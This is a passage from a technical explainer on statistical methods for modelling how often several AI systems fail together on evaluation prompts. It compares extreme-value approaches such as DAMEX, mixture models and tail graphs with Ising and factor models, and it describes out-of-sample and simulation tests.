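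The block model from Capel and colleagues suits this pool in one respect, because it replaces the 15 pairwise parameters with three: one for each developer and one for pairs across developers. In simulations with 15 variables in three blocks, it recovered the blocks almost perfectly from the 630 most extreme of 10,000 observations. But it is still a Hüsler-Reiss model, so it requires every χ to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Its blocks group systems that have the same pattern of dependence, and these need not be systems that fail while the others do well.

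### Finding the groups that fail together

Statisticians call a group of variables an extreme direction if its members can be extreme together while the other variables stay small. Six systems have 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible groups, and 67 systems have about 1.5 × 10²⁰.

The DAMEX algorithm, by Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon, groups extreme observations by which variables exceed a small fraction of the largest one. This works badly at moderate thresholds. Values on the Pareto scale are never below 1, so if the fraction is 1%, no system can fall below 1% of the largest value until that value exceeds 100. At a 95% threshold, the algorithm would therefore treat every prompt whose worst answer is between a one-in-20 and a one-in-100 failure as a failure of all six systems.

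*Statistical inference for extremal directions in high-dimensional spaces* (Butsch and Fasen-Hartmann, 2026) uses a projection that sets small values to exactly zero. It subtracts the same amount from every value and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the amount so that the remaining values add up to 1. Suppose a prompt's six values, divided by the threshold, are 1.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02. Subtracting 0.55 leaves 0.65 for A, 0.35 for B and zero for the other four, so the prompt counts towards the group A–B.

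Counting every group that appears in the data overestimates the number of real ones, because some prompts land in a group by chance or because they are not extreme enough. Butsch and Fasen-Hartmann use information criteria to decide how many of the most frequent groups to keep. *Information criteria for the number of directions of extremes in high-dimensional data* (2024) develops procedures that choose the threshold at the same time. These methods identify the groups but do not describe how the scores depend on one another within a group.

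Mourahib, Kiriliouk and Segers (2025) estimate both in *A penalized least-squares estimator for extreme-value models with multiple extreme directions*. Their mixture model replaces each factor in the max-linear model with a random vector, which can follow a Hüsler-Reiss distribution. Each column of the coefficient matrix then describes one group, and a zero in a system's row means the system does not belong to that group. In the example with two developers, the rows are (0.4, 0.6, 0) for each of A, B and C and (0.4, 0, 0.6) for each of D, E and F.

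The estimator fits the coefficients and dependence parameters to the observed rates at which at least one of several systems is extreme. A penalty pushes small coefficients to zero. The algorithm starts with one group and adds groups one at a time until an estimated group is empty.

In simulations with four variables and four true groups, Mourahib and colleagues' method began to recover exactly the right groups at about 1,500 observations, using the most extreme 8%. It did so even when they fitted the wrong type of distribution within the groups. DAMEX did worse even with samples of around 100,000, and it consistently reported a group of all four variables that did not exist. Their method was less accurate when they added heavy-tailed noise, which also made each variable extreme on its own.

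Mourahib and colleagues then applied both methods to the Danube floods. DAMEX found only the group of all five stations they studied. Their method gave that group the largest weight but also found four smaller groups, including one of three stations on rivers from the Alps. However, it takes much more computation than DAMEX. Choosing the penalty took about three minutes on 15 processor cores for four variables and 1,000 observations. The researchers had also reduced the 31 Danube stations to five before starting.

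### Models for pass/fail marks

An Ising model is a graphical model for data with two possible values. If x_i is 1 when system i fails and 0 when it passes, the probability of a pattern is proportional to

exp{Σ_i h_i x_i + Σ_{i<j} J_ij x_i x_j}.

Two systems have no edge when J_ij is zero, so their marks are independent given the marks of the other four. The model has 21 parameters for six systems. An analyst can estimate them with logistic regressions that predict each system's mark from the other five.

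The Ising model is also built from pairs, so its results for larger groups depend on assumptions. In the earlier three-system example, it gives an all-fail rate of 0.64%, close to the 0.6% from the hidden-normal model. This agreement does not support either figure, because neither model includes an effect for triples. A more general log-linear model can include such effects, but for six systems it needs 20 more parameters, one for each triple.

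Factor models instead explain joint failures by a few hidden causes. The copula that Turkmen and colleagues used with equal correlations has one factor for all the models. For the imagined pool, the evaluator could add a factor for each developer:

Z_j = √ρ₀ U + √ρ₁ V + √(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) ξ_j.

U is shared by all six systems, V is shared by the three systems from one developer, and ξ_j is specific to system j. The hidden correlation is ρ₀ + ρ₁ between systems from the same developer and ρ₀ between systems from different developers. An item response model similarly treats each prompt's difficulty as a common cause. Both kinds of model need few parameters and can give a failure probability for any group of systems, but those probabilities depend on the assumed distributions.

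### Which method suits the six systems?

The table summarises what each method would provide for this pool.

| Method | Data needed | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counts | Marks | Joint failure rate for each group, with an interval | No extrapolation |
| Common-shock model | Marks | Share of prompts that defeat all six, or one developer's three | Other failures assumed independent |
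| Ising model | Marks | Which marks are related given the others | No severity and no separate effect for triples |
| Factor or item response model | Marks | Effects of difficulty and developer | Relies on assumed distributions |
| Group detection | Continuous scores | Groups that fail badly together, and how often | No dependence within groups |
| Max-linear model | Continuous scores | Hidden causes and how strongly each affects each system | Fixed proportions between scores |
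| Mixture model | Continuous scores | Groups and the dependence within them | Heavy computation |
| Tail graph | Continuous scores, χ above zero for every pair | Γ and the conditional structure of extremes | No ties, separate groups or effects for triples |

Counting is enough if the evaluator only wants to know how often all six systems fail. The evaluator can use group detection or the mixture model to test directly whether the second developer's systems are unaffected by the first's worst failures.

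A tail graph is useful when the evaluator has several hundred exceedances per system, finds asymptotic dependence for every pair and wants to know which scores are still informative once the others are known. For example, it could show whether A and D are related only through C. Having fewer parameters matters less with six systems, which have only 15 pairs, than with a large pool.

### A test on new prompts

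An evaluator who is unsure which model to use can test each one on prompts not used to fit it. The evaluator randomly splits the 20,000 prompts in half, keeping rewordings of the same request together. The evaluator then fits the models to one half at the 95% threshold and uses each model to predict how many prompts in the other half will exceed the 99% threshold for two, three or all six systems.

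The normal copula is the obvious alternative to the Hüsler-Reiss model. Suppose every pair looks like the earlier normal pair at the 95% threshold, so that the copula has a correlation of 0.8 and the Hüsler-Reiss model has a Γ of about 1.9. The table gives both models' forecasts for 10,000 new prompts.

| Systems that exceed | Threshold | Normal copula | Hüsler-Reiss model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given pair | 99% | 38 | 50 |
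| All six | 99% | 10 | 22 |
| All six | 99.9% | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The forecasts differ more for all six systems than for a pair. If the copula were right, fewer than one test in a thousand would have 22 or more joint failures of all six systems at the 99% threshold. This calculation ignores errors in the estimated parameters.

The evaluator should include two simpler forecasts. One is the number of joint exceedances at the 99% threshold in the fitting half, which requires no model. The other is one fifth of the number at the 95% threshold, which assumes only that χ and the corresponding probabilities for larger groups have levelled off. If this second forecast does as well as the Hüsler-Reiss model, the data support asymptotic dependence but give no particular reason to use the Hüsler-Reiss family.

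The evaluator can avoid choosing a favourable comparison afterwards by scoring the copula, the Hüsler-Reiss model and the mixture model on all 64 patterns of which systems exceed the threshold. Each model's score is the total log probability it gave to the observed patterns. The mixture model should do better than the other two if many failures are confined to one developer's systems.

The test becomes weak at higher thresholds. At 99.9%, the two models predict 0.5 and 2.2 joint failures of all six systems, so observing one would be consistent with either model. Engelke and colleagues point out in their review of extrapolation that ordinary cross-validation does not work for regions with so few data. A model that does better at the 99% threshold could still be wrong about one-in-a-million failures.

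### Simulated data with a known answer

Simulations can show whether the whole procedure would find the right answer with the available data. The evaluator generates tables with six systems and 20,000 prompts, then processes them exactly like the real one, including any rounding of the scores. At least four kinds of table are useful:

- Hüsler-Reiss extremes with a known graph, such as a chain.
- Jointly normal scores, for which every χ is zero.
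- Extremes that often affect only one developer's systems.
- Independent scores with a few faulty prompts that give every system its worst score.

For the chain, the evaluator can count how often the estimated graph has the correct edges. In the other tables, the Hüsler-Reiss model is wrong, so the evaluator checks how often the diagnostics and the test on new prompts reject it. For the faulty prompts, the evaluator checks whether reading the most extreme cases would have revealed them.

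Sampling directly from a limiting distribution would make the task too easy, because real scores only approach the limit. Mourahib and colleagues therefore added lighter-tailed noise to their simulated extremes. An evaluator can do the same and repeat each simulation about 100 times. If the procedure often misses edges in the chain, the evaluator should not rely on individual edges in the real graph.
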